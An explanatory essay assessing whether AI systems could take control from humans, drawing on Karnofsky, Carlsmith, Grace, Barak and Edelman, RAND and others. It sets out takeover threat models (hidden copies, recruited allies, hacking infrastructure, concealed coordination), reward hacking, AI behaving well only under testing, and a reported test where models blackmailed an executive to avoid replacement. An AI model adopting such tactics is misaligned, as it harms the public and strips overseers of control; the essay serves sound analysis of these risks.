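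Like the trading AI's staff, these workers might not know they were working for an AI, and they could not decide to stop helping it until they found out. AI models have already out-persuaded professional fundraisers in text chats, so an AI could probably persuade some of its helpers to keep working for it. An AI that is good at hacking could also threaten to cut off water or electricity to a city whose engineers had walked out.

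Shutting off the power would stop every AI that relied on the grid, but it would also shut down hospitals and disrupt supplies of food and clean water, which people can't do without for long. A stored copy of an AI would have the advantage in a long stand-off because it can stay switched off for years without harm, though someone or something would have to switch it back on. Being able to cut the power gives people real leverage, but they would be reluctant to use it unless they were sure of the danger.

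Humans are likely to have the most leverage where an AI needs many people openly and for a long time, or a few people it can't replace. An AI that depended on a million helpers would constantly risk one of them sabotaging it or telling the authorities. Keeping a whole industry loyal for decades is also much harder than persuading one engineer for an afternoon. Some skills are so rare that a few hundred specialists could cause serious trouble by refusing to help, and they could organise more easily than a million people could.

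### Could AI run without human maintainers?

RAND, an American research organisation, examined AI's dependence on people in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For the report, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to work out how an AI might kill every human through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate. They considered only whether an AI could do this, not whether it would want to.

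Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that aim, control physical systems such as chemical plants, get people to help while hiding its plans, and keep running without human support. It would need to keep running because people are hard to wipe out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of the population would leave more than 800,000 survivors, whom the AI would still have to find.

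An attack of this kind would be close to suicide for an AI that still relied on human workers. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND team expected that after enough deaths, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". But the team could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases, and it treated deliberate heating of the climate as a genuine threat.

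An AI that wanted control would not need to kill the people who maintain it. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to RAND by the Dutch campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI in control could order people to do what it wanted and would have no reason to hurry. It could keep them working until it had built machines to replace them. AI's need for human maintenance is therefore a good reason to doubt that it will suddenly exterminate humanity, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could rule.

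AI would need human workers for different lengths of time at power stations, data centres and chip factories. Coal and gas power stations need regular fuel deliveries, and storms and faults often damage the grid, so much of the electricity supply would probably fail within days or weeks if everyone stopped work. But an AI would not need the whole grid. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could run for a long time with far less human help. Solar panels commonly last 25 years or more, although the electronics that connect them need replacing sooner.

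Chips in a data centre fail a few at a time. Meta recorded about 220 unexpected interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. If each interruption had meant a dead chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would fail each year, and roughly half would still work after seven years without replacements. Pumps, fans and power supplies might fail sooner, but they are much simpler to replace, and a robot would not need much skill to swap them.

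Chip factories would probably remain a bottleneck the longest. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it buys parts from thousands of suppliers. Even with government support and its own experienced engineers, TSMC, the leading chipmaker, took more than three years to build its first factory in Arizona and start large-scale production. An AI working without people would have to reproduce much of this supply chain, though it could delay doing so by using the chips it already had.

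Nobody can say with confidence when robots will be able to do all of this. The date of around 2060 in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario comes from a model of the American economy's past, and it concerns the whole economy rather than the smaller part that AI needs to survive. AI that was very good at research might design better robots sooner. But robots need testing in the real world, and if a robot's hand fails after a thousand hours of use, the test has to run that long to reveal the fault.

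Restrepo's model suggests that leverage might end abruptly. If computing power is plentiful and the only obstacle to automating a task is that nobody has worked out how, the workers who do it can earn very high wages until someone succeeds. Their pay then drops at once to the cost of running the machine. So workers at the last few bottlenecks could seem more important than ever shortly before they stopped being necessary. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an early version of this pattern in its most extreme scenario, where pay for cognitive work is 11.5 per cent lower by 2030 than it would have been without AI, while pay for other work grows faster than it would have.

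High pay also gives companies a reason to automate the work. Jones and Tonetti assume in their model that businesses automate the tasks where labour is most expensive, and a shortage of electricians or chip engineers would make those jobs obvious targets. Companies would remove these bottlenecks to save money, without any AI forcing them to, and might finish before most people had reason to see the bottlenecks as protection.

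Governments could require people to do some essential tasks, such as operating the main switches at power stations or carrying out certain steps in chip factories. This would cost money and slow production, so a country that did it alone would be at a disadvantage. Only the people doing these tasks would have leverage, and the rest of the population would have to trust them to use it.

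## Could people using AI keep up with AI acting on its own?

People who want to keep power can use AI themselves, as well as withhold their work. Tests that compare an AI with an unaided person leave this out. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that an AI agent should be compared with a person using the best AI tools of the day. An agent that made pictures would be far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator.

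Grace argues that if people always have tools about as good as AI agents, the agents may never gain an overwhelming lead at important tasks. People would still fall behind, but slowly enough to respond, for example by subsidising human work. She also expects trust to favour people, because an employer who can't tell what an AI agent wants has a reason to choose people with tools, even if they do the work slightly worse.

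Even so, an agent might keep three advantages. Developers may be unable to train equally good tools without producing agents by accident. An agent can take the final goal into account at every step, while a tool has information only about its own part of the job. And using one's own skill is quicker than using a tool. Grace thinks this last advantage matters mostly for brief and unimportant tasks. Someone who is fast at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to use a calculator.

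### Powerful tools that are not agents

Grace's objection depends on people having powerful AI that does not pursue plans of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, pictures such AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) gives the example of a superhuman Google Translate that catches subtleties even a native speaker would miss. It would outperform every human translator but have no use for money or allies.

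Drexler includes AI research among the services. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he describes research and development as a set of fairly narrow technical tasks that AI could automate. AI could then improve very quickly without any single system controlling the process, and people would receive each improvement as a new tool. An agent brilliant at AI research would have to compete with people who had equally good research services.

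In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler judged that his model fitted the age of language models quite well, although the technology had developed very differently than he expected. Companies have since put much more effort into agents. A coding agent still has a limited task, but it chooses its own steps for hours at a time. Customers want this because managing dozens of narrow services takes a lot of work, and someone who just wants to get rich would rather own an agent that earns money than a set of tools for earning it.

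Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Grace in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the comparison should be of power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Like Henrich, they trace human power to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than to better brains. They count AI as one more tool, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

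Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of power covers only what Bales calls power-to, the ability to change the world. A new technology can increase this ability for everyone while shifting control from one group to another, as guns and ocean-going ships did. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission when considering the risk of a takeover.

One of their testable predictions is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best human forecasters were still ahead, scoring 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model on a scale where lower is better. Based on the trend, the institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. The prediction would be refuted only if AI then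 pulled clearly ahead.

They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment in which AI raised three times as much for charity as professional canvassers doesn't settle this, because people often give to charity willingly. But the same research also counts against their claim that superhuman speed is irrelevant in most areas. The AI lost its advantage over champion debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. A debater with an AI assistant would have to either spend time reading each draft before sending it or let the assistant reply alone.

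### Does AI's advantage shrink as plans get longer?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give a more specific reason to think that people could keep up. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), they imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They accept, for the sake of argument, that an AI could plan over several years, but they doubt that its plans would be much better than those of the human executive, who could use AI for everything except the long-term strategy.

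Their main reason is that the world is chaotic, in the loose sense that small uncertainties grow into large ones. A simple model shows how quickly this uses up an advantage. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast that starts with error *e* becomes useless, at error *E*, after:

t = d × log₂(E / e)

If forecast errors double every two days, a forecaster whose starting information is a thousand times more accurate can forecast only about 20 days further ahead. An AI that knew far more than its rivals might therefore be much better than them at predicting next week but hardly any better at predicting the next decade.

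Barak and Edelman also argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, the leaders of human organisations should come from the top 0.1 per cent in cognitive ability, about 3 standard deviations above average. On Swedish army entrance tests, the chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. This is weak evidence, since companies also choose leaders for their contacts, experience and trustworthiness. Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 at the smallest to 0.85 at the largest, so cognitive ability may still help.

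Their last reason is that people can often use a plan they could not have devised. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to win market share, and its human boss can judge whether that makes sense. Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it, which is why universities can teach undergraduates quantum mechanics. The AI firm would have an advantage only from strategies that nobody could explain, and Barak and Edelman doubt a sensible board would follow those blindly.

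One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI has to find only one long plan that gives it a significant advantage, while they would have to rule out every such plan. Unpredictability also gives little protection in a contest. Cortés could not have predicted the smallpox epidemic, but he had allies and ships when it came. Money, allies and computing power are useful in most possible futures, so unpredictability may favour whoever collects them and adapts fastest, even if nobody can predict more than a few months ahead.

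AI has changed a lot since 2022, when Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. They expected long tasks to remain a basic obstacle because a system that gets a reward only at the end learns little if it rarely gets there. If each step has a chance *q* of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through *H* steps is:

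(1 − q)^H

With a 1 per cent risk of error at each step, an AI system gets through 100 steps without error 37 per cent of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. If the risk falls to 0.1 per cent, it gets through 1,000 steps 37 per cent of the time, and a system that notices its mistakes and goes back to fix them can do better still. Developers now use reinforcement learning on long programming and mathematics tasks, and the best models complete work that takes experts many hours.

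However, most of this work is short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense. They count writing software to a specification as short-term because someone can test the result when it is finished. A long-term goal takes years and involves many people, and no one can reliably judge the result until the plan has run its course. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering but failed at deciding what was worth pursuing, roughly as Barak and Edelman would expect. Longer time horizons have weakened their claim about training more than their claim about strategy, and no AI has yet had several years to carry out one plan.

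### What happens when people and AI work together

After losing to the computer Deep Blue, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each side is a person working with a program, according to the technology magazine Verdict. In the 1990s and 2000s, these teams consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament of this kind since DeepMind released AlphaZero, presumably because the human player would add nothing.

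The ratings show why. According to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the best programs are above 3600. Under the Elo system, which chess uses to rate players, the weaker player's expected score per game is:

1 / (1 + 10^(718/400)) ≈ 0.016

Carlsen at his best could therefore expect fewer than two points from a hundred games against the program. The figure is rough, since programs are rated mainly on games against other programs. But a person working with a program that strong will usually make the move worse by overruling it.

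Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, when they combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to outperform the better partner when it was the person and to underperform it when it was the AI. They did worse at making decisions than at creating content. Nearly all the AI systems in these experiments are now obsolete, so the averages are mostly of historical interest, but the reason for the pattern still applies.

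Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor working alone would get 70 right. The doctor overrules the AI 20 times. Five of these changes correct a mistake and 15 replace a right answer with a wrong one, so together they get 80 right, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve its results, but only if they can tell when it is wrong.

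In practice, it is hard for people using AI to keep up with AI acting on its own. In a trial of 50 American doctors, published in 2024, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult diagnoses, only slightly more than the 74 per cent scored by those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it.

Members of the public gained even less in an Oxford study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. About 1,300 people read a scenario describing a patient and had to work out what might be wrong. The language models identified a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when researchers gave them the scenario directly. People using the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people using their usual methods. Some left out important symptoms, and others overlooked correct suggestions.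 The problem arose in a task that people had good reason to take seriously, whereas Grace expected awkward interfaces to matter mostly for quick, unimportant tasks.

AI can also slow experts down. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks from their own software projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, though afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. In February 2026, METR reported newer data in which some of the same programmers took about 18 per cent less time with AI. That estimate was uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. However, many programmers had refused to do certain tasks without AI, so the estimate probably missed some of the benefit.

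How much AI speeds people up depends partly on how they divide the work with it. Zora Wang and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared 48 workers with AI agents on jobs such as data analysis and design. Workers who used AI for some of the steps were about 24 per cent faster, while those who handed over the whole job were about 18 per cent slower because they had to check and fix the result. Agents working alone were much faster and cheaper than people, but their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data.

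Together these studies support Grace's objection only for tasks where people still know something the AI doesn't. In mid-2026 these probably included research and business strategy, but they have not included chess for years. People lose this advantage once the AI is good enough that they can no longer tell its mistakes from its insights, even if it still makes some mistakes.

### How many copies could there be?

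Even a good team of one person and one AI might lose to very many AIs. Ngo doubts that a single modern person could take over the Stone Age world, despite knowing far more than anyone in it. That person might know that steel and antibiotics exist but would have no mine or laboratory, and would need other people just to eat. Grace similarly points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted mathematician of his time, worked on it. So an AI somewhat cleverer than any person probably could not match the achievements of a whole society alone.

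A time traveller is one person, however, and software can run in many copies. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He wanted to show that AI could defeat humanity without being much more intelligent than people. His estimate rests on these assumptions:

- The first AI that can do roughly any job a person can do remotely arrives around 2036, as a single system.
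- Training it takes 10³⁰ computing operations.
- Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, and each copy does about as much as one person.
- Whoever trained it can use the same amount of computing again to run copies.

Dividing the third assumption into the second gives the total running time:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power.

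Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the human brain. Both figures are very uncertain, and the number of copies depends on their ratio. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing, there would be about 3 million copies, closer in number to the workforce of a large company than to the population of a rival civilisation.

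We can repeat the calculation with more recent numbers. Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If one agent needs 10¹³ operations a second, a plausible but rough figure, the same amount of computing could run 1.6 million agents for a year. Karnofsky's total is 200 times larger. But developers can use more computing to run agents than they used for training. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run up to 171 million frontier agents, which comes close to Karnofsky's figure about nine years early.

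Epoch AI is counting how many agents all the world's chips could support, and rival companies and governments own those chips. Today's agents also can't do every job a person could do remotely, so a hundred million of them are not equivalent to a hundred million skilled people.

If a company runs 100 million AI agents as tools that do what customers ask, the customers gain power. Grace argues that we need to know how much AI labour goes towards the AIs' own goals. If a tenth of those agents had such goals and could spend 1 per cent of their time on them without anyone noticing, their work would equal that of 100,000 full-time agents, about the number of people who built the atomic bomb. They would still have to do this work in short intervals without getting caught.

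### When speed matters

AI's speed adds to its advantage in numbers and is harder for people to match with tools. Narayanan and Kapoor cite nuclear reactors as an example of a fast process that people already manage. Engineers automate the parts that need quick reactions and keep control of the whole system. This works because engineers know in advance what the automatic part has to do, and because a reactor does not look for ways around its controls.

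An intelligent opponent would exploit the delay when people must approve what their AI does. In a cyberattack where each side makes 200 decisions, an AI that takes ten seconds over each one would finish in about 33 minutes. If the defenders had an equally good AI but a person spent five minutes approving each decision, they would need more than 17 hours. They could keep up by approving a general plan and letting their AI carry it out, but then it would be acting on its own too. In fast conflicts, people will tend to give their AI this freedom.

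Many other contests are slower. Passing a law, building a factory and testing a drug take months or years, and most of that time is not spent thinking. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait for concrete to set or a drug trial to finish. People with good tools would have time to consider its moves and respond, as long as they noticed them.

### Would the copies act as one force?

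Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate against people because he is asking whether such an attack could succeed, and he leaves the question of why it would happen for later. He concludes that human civilisation would be in serious trouble if a population of that size turned against it. Whether the copies would attack together depends on their goals, how well they can cooperate, and whether they can get enough computing power.

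Copies of one model share its flaws. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines up to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three leading models. He says this would amount to about ten minds deciding almost everything.

A misaligned majority can be much more likely when AIs all come from the same model. Suppose there are ten groups of AIs, equal in size, each with a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. If the groups are independent, the chance that at least six are misaligned is about 0.015 per cent. If they all come from the same model, either all or none are misaligned, so the chance is 10 per cent. The chance for real models from different companies would fall in between, because developers use similar data and methods.

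Even so, misaligned AIs are not automatically allies. Two copies of a chess program have the same goal of winning, which makes them opponents when they play each other. Copies of an AI would be natural allies if they all aimed for the same state of the world. But if each aimed only to finish its own task, they would have no more reason to unite than two people applying for the same job. Models with different aims could still make a deal, but each would have to trust the others to keep it.

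Developers can influence how well AIs cooperate. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo suggests that developers may have to choose during training between making individual AIs more intelligent and running more copies so that they learn to cooperate on a larger scale. Developers could also encourage or discourage detailed communication between AIs. Commercial pressure probably favours cooperation, since customers want teams of agents that can share a large job.

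Adding more agents does not always help. In the 2025 paper *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues from Google and MIT tested teams of agents. On a financial analysis task that was easy to divide into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Newer models may coordinate better. But these teams could talk openly, while AIs plotting against their owners would have to hide their messages and work out which other agents were on their side.

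AIs acting on their own would also need computers. Grace points out that AI systems generally don't own property or receive wages, so the money they earn goes to their owners. Karnofsky answers that they could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or break into a company's systems and make it look as if they were still doing their normal work. He imagines them setting up a hidden headquarters, perhaps underground, with a huge population of AIs.

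A hidden population of that size is hard to believe. An Nvidia H100, which became a common AI chip in 2023, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run ten copies on his assumptions. A million copies would need 100,000 chips and, with cooling, roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, as much as more than 100,000 American homes use. Somebody would notice that much electricity being used anywhere but an ordinary data centre. A thousand copies would need only 100 chips, which an ally could rent without attracting attention. Better chips will each run more copies, but for now AIs would find it much easier to hide a thousand copies than a million, and the million would have to stay inside data centres that people already own.

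People might also have AIs on their side. Most people who fear an attack by AI would want other AIs to look for security holes, watch for suspicious behaviour and help fight back. Barak and Edelman hope that AIs with only short-term goals could do much of this work. Defenders would start with large advantages because they could openly use the world's computers, power stations and armies. If even half of all AIs were loyal, the rest would face people and AIs together, so Karnofsky's comparison of AIs with humans would no longer describe the two sides.

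Karnofsky does not think this kind of balance would help if the AIs had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate with one another. He is right if the loyal AIs only appear loyal. Defenders who used the same model as the attackers would be especially exposed, since the flaw that turned the attacking AIs against people would probably exist in their own. They would be safer with models from several developers, trained in different ways, although this would cost more and the models might still share some flaws.

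## Can a less capable party stay in charge of a more capable one?

People who defend themselves with loyal AIs would be giving orders to systems that are better at the job than they are. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that this arrangement can last once the gap in ability is large. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, an interview by Zhao (2025), he says the only case he knows of a much less intelligent being controlling a much more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

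The baby succeeds because mothers evolved to respond. A mother can't bear the sound of crying, hormones reward her for looking after the baby, and she really cares about it. Hinton wants developers to build AI that cares about people the same way. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he told a conference in August 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

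But a baby is hardly in charge. Its mother feeds it when it cries, but she decides where it lives and what it may play with. If power means getting what one wants even when others resist, the baby has very little. Hinton's exception is an example of a weak party staying safe, and people cared for by AI mothers could live well and still have no say over the future. Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie's *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes him as saying that "an assistant is someone you can fire" but "you can't fire your mother". Humanity also might never catch up with its AI the way a baby grows up to match its mother.

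In a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never "flicked the off switch to humanity", even though they had reasons to. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would do this better than we do.

The comparison with chimpanzees proves little about AI. Chimpanzees had no way to switch humans off, and they did not know that their species was losing a contest. People know where the data centres are and have been discussing the danger from AI for decades.

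A better reason for doubt is that people may have an off switch and be unable to use it. Hinton expects a clever AI to tell whoever controls the switch that without the AI the electricity would fail and people would starve, an argument that would be most persuasive if it were true. In Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom points out that even systems with no will of their own, such as the internet, can be hard to switch off. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, adds that powerful people come to benefit from such systems, which is one reason a society that regretted Facebook would struggle to get rid of it. An AI that people depend on could be hard to switch off even if it weren't cleverer than they are, so an off switch is useful only if people can manage for a while without the AI.

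### How people control experts

People often rely on others who know much more than they do, and usually keep some control over them. Shareholders, for example, tend to know far less about a company than its managers, but they can sell their shares, vote out the directors and sue. Managers at Enron, an American energy company, hid huge debts with accounts that the auditor approved. Sceptical investors and journalists began asking questions in 2001, and the company was bankrupt by December. Shareholders lost nearly everything they had invested, though several managers went to prison. Anyone could sell their shares without understanding the accounts, but exposing the fraud took people who could read accounts about as well as Enron's managers could write them.

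Patients rely on licensing, the courts and other doctors, and above all on the fact that most doctors want them to get better. These protections failed the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 of them over 23 years. In early 1998 another doctor noticed how many of Shipman's patients were dying and reported it, but the police found nothing. Shipman had deceived people about medicine for decades, but he was caught after he forged a patient's will so badly that her daughter, a solicitor, recognized it as a fake.

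Most voters couldn't set interest rates, but they can see whether prices have doubled and vote out the politicians who appoint the experts. Opposition parties and journalists have their own reasons to look for experts who disagree. This oversight works well when results appear within a few years, but badly for a problem such as storing nuclear waste, because today's voters will be dead before anyone knows whether the experts were right.

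A child monarch is probably the closest human parallel to people governed by a superior AI, since a small child cannot judge a regent's work or dismiss him. In 1483 Richard, Duke of Gloucester, became protector of his twelve-year-old nephew, Edward V of England. Richard took the crown less than three months after the boy's reign began, and the boy disappeared. But when Louis XIV of France became king at four, his mother, Anne of Austria, and her chief minister preserved the throne for him through a civil war. Unlike Richard, who stood to gain if his nephew did not rule, Anne wanted her son to be king.

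| Weaker party | Main protections | Does the enforcer need to be as capable as the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Power to dismiss managers, law, auditors, selling shares | Yes, to find hidden fraud; no, to dismiss managers or sell |
| Patients | Doctors' values, licensing, other doctors, law | Usually, to recognise bad treatment; no, to make an arrest |
| Voters | Elections, rival parties and experts, a free press | No, if results are visible; yes, if they are delayed or disputed |
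| Child monarchs | A regent's loyalty, rival nobles, custom | Yes, because the child can enforce nothing |

Shared values are the only protection here that works without an enforcer. The others need people who can notice and punish a betrayal, though these people don't have to match the expert at the expert's job. A police officer can arrest a surgeon without knowing how to operate. But this works because the surgeon's advantage over the police is limited to surgery and doesn't extend to escaping from custody or misleading a court.

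An AI that outperformed people only at medicine would be in the surgeon's position. One that was better at hacking, persuasion and strategy would surpass people in the skills that investigators, judges and police use to control everyone else. Carlsmith similarly thinks that an AI skilled at one kind of research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, would be much less dangerous than one with all those skills and about as useful for curing cancer. Human experience with experts is therefore reassuring about only some kinds of partial superiority.

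Hinton told Zhao that only other AI mothers could restrain a rogue one. AI Impacts lists the more hopeful counterargument that people avoid being overpowered by companies, which are more competent than any individual, and could likewise keep track of which AIs are trustworthy and make them compete for users. However, people can choose well between companies only if they can tell good service from bad, and the regulators who help them are large organisations too. If people could no longer judge an AI's work themselves, they would have to trust other AIs to judge it.

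### What economics can and cannot say

Economists call these arrangements principal-agent problems. The principal, such as a patient, relies on an agent, such as a doctor, to act on their behalf. The agent knows more and may want something different. A better contract isn't enough to solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that human contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. A contract to supply peas may not mention what happens if the peas are rotten. Instructions to an AI also have gaps, which the AI has to fill.

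A simple model shows why it costs money to keep an agent honest. Suppose an agent can gain *g* by cheating, and the principal has a probability *p* of noticing and dismissing the agent. The agent then loses *R*, the amount by which this job pays better than the next best one. An agent who cares only about money stays honest if:

p × R ≥ g, or R ≥ g / p

Economists call this extra pay an agency rent. If cheating is worth £1,000 and the principal notices half the time, the job must pay £2,000 more than the alternative. If the principal notices only one time in a hundred, the job must pay £100,000 more. A more capable agent would probably hide its cheating better, which lowers *p*, and could do more with whatever it took, which raises *g*. If cheating could win an agent control of the whole business, the owner might have nothing valuable enough to offer. The model also assumes that the principal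 can dismiss the agent.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks economics counts against fears of an AI takeover. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had imagined that "an automated corporation may just take the money and run", and that society might eventually be unable to recover when many automated systems failed together. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replies that this doesn't fit what economists have learned about agency failures. A rejoinder, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, objects that human agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it. On this view, Hanson's argument depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to stop an AI from abusing its position, which is the point in dispute.

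Carlier and Davidson (2020) concluded in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that the literature's findings don't transfer easily to AI. Economists have rarely modelled agents more intelligent than their principals, and small changes in their models' assumptions can change the results. Agency rents are also too narrow a measure, because they capture only part of what people fear from AI. They don't cover an AI seizing the principal's property, for example.

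Carlier and Davidson think economists could usefully extend the models. Rents might let AI agents build up wealth and influence, so it would help to know how large those rents could get. So far, economics proves neither Hanson's view that the danger is small nor his critics' view that it is large.

### People choose what they build

Carlsmith's most important objection to the chimpanzee comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution on purpose, whereas developers shape an AI's objectives, test it and decide where to use it. People who delegate to more capable people have never had this advantage. A patient, for example, cannot design a doctor and test that doctor on a thousand simulated emergencies before deciding whether to let them treat anyone.

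If developers could reliably give an AI the goals they intended, its superior ability would be no reason to fear that it would turn on them. Carlsmith replies that they may fail, and he describes two ways this could happen.

Developers often train an AI on a proxy, a measure that usually goes along with what they want but isn't the same thing. In one experiment, people rated how well a simulated robot hand grasped an object, and the AI learned to place the hand where it only appeared to grasp the object. A more capable system could earn high ratings by hiding its mistakes or manipulating its raters.

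Even a perfect measure of success may not produce the right goal. Suppose developers train an AI to find the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The AI may learn to look for green arrows instead, and nobody will notice until it enters a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Carlsmith compares this with human evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who want sex and status, and who use birth control.

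An AI that understood what people want but pursued something else could behave well during testing because it knew what the testers were looking for. Rare failures are hard to find even if the AI isn't hiding anything. If a system misbehaves in one use out of 10,000, the chance of seeing this in 1,000 tests is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095

The developer would probably release the system, and a million uses would produce about a hundred failures. People could learn from those failures if they were small and visible.

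Carlsmith thinks that correcting problems as they appear in weaker AI systems "could well be enough to avert catastrophe". Weaker systems are easier to stop and more likely to misbehave where someone will notice. A laboratory that saw an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet could shut it down. More serious incidents might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. People have held back from technologies before. They have avoided human cloning, and several countries built fewer nuclear power stations after serious accidents.

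Carlsmith gives several reasons not to rely on this. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If developers punish an AI for lying, they may teach it to tell only the lies they can't detect. Warnings could also become rarer as systems improve, because a more capable AI can better predict which attempts to gain power would fail and avoid them. Developers might then appear to have fixed the problem. Some companies and governments may press ahead anyway, for profit or because they think the risk is low, and cautious ones may fear falling behind. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which decades of scientific agreement have not solved. Problems are also harder to correct if AI improves so quickly that the next system arrives before people understand what went wrong with the last.

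### Would AI try to take control?

An AI can have the wrong goal without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, supplies only town A when it should also supply town B. That might do serious harm, but it wouldn't threaten humanity's future. The AI would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its planning, or stopped engineers from taking back control of the grid.

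The usual reason to expect this second kind of behaviour is that gaining resources, staying switched on, keeping one's current goals and becoming more capable all help with almost any goal. Hinton expects intelligent AI agents to develop two such subgoals "very quickly", to stay alive and to get more control. The argument also gives some support to his idea of AI mothers, since an AI that cared about people would have a reason to protect that goal from change. But an AI with a harmful goal would have the same reason to protect it.

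Ngo writes in *AGI safety from first principles* that human success also depended on a drive to survive and thrive. Developers have no reason to copy that drive, which casts doubt on the argument that AI would seek power. Carlsmith answers that the argument rests on what power is useful for, so AI needn't inherit human instincts. He also considers the objection that most people don't especially want power. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, he notes, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People's restraint may therefore depend partly on power being hard to get, and a very capable AI might find it easy to get.

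Still, Carlsmith considers this one of the steps in his argument most likely to mislead. Developers will punish power-seeking whenever they see it, which evolution never did, and an AI might learn not to consider such plans at all. He thinks this would be delicate to train, because the AI would have to understand how power works while consistently ignoring how useful power would be.

Until recently there was almost no direct evidence on the question. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found many cases of AI systems exploiting badly specified goals, such as one that drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing a race. But she found no public example of an AI seeking power against its developers' wishes, and called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

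In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email assistants at a fictional company. In one version of the test, the assistant learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. But Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, and said it knew of no such case in real use.

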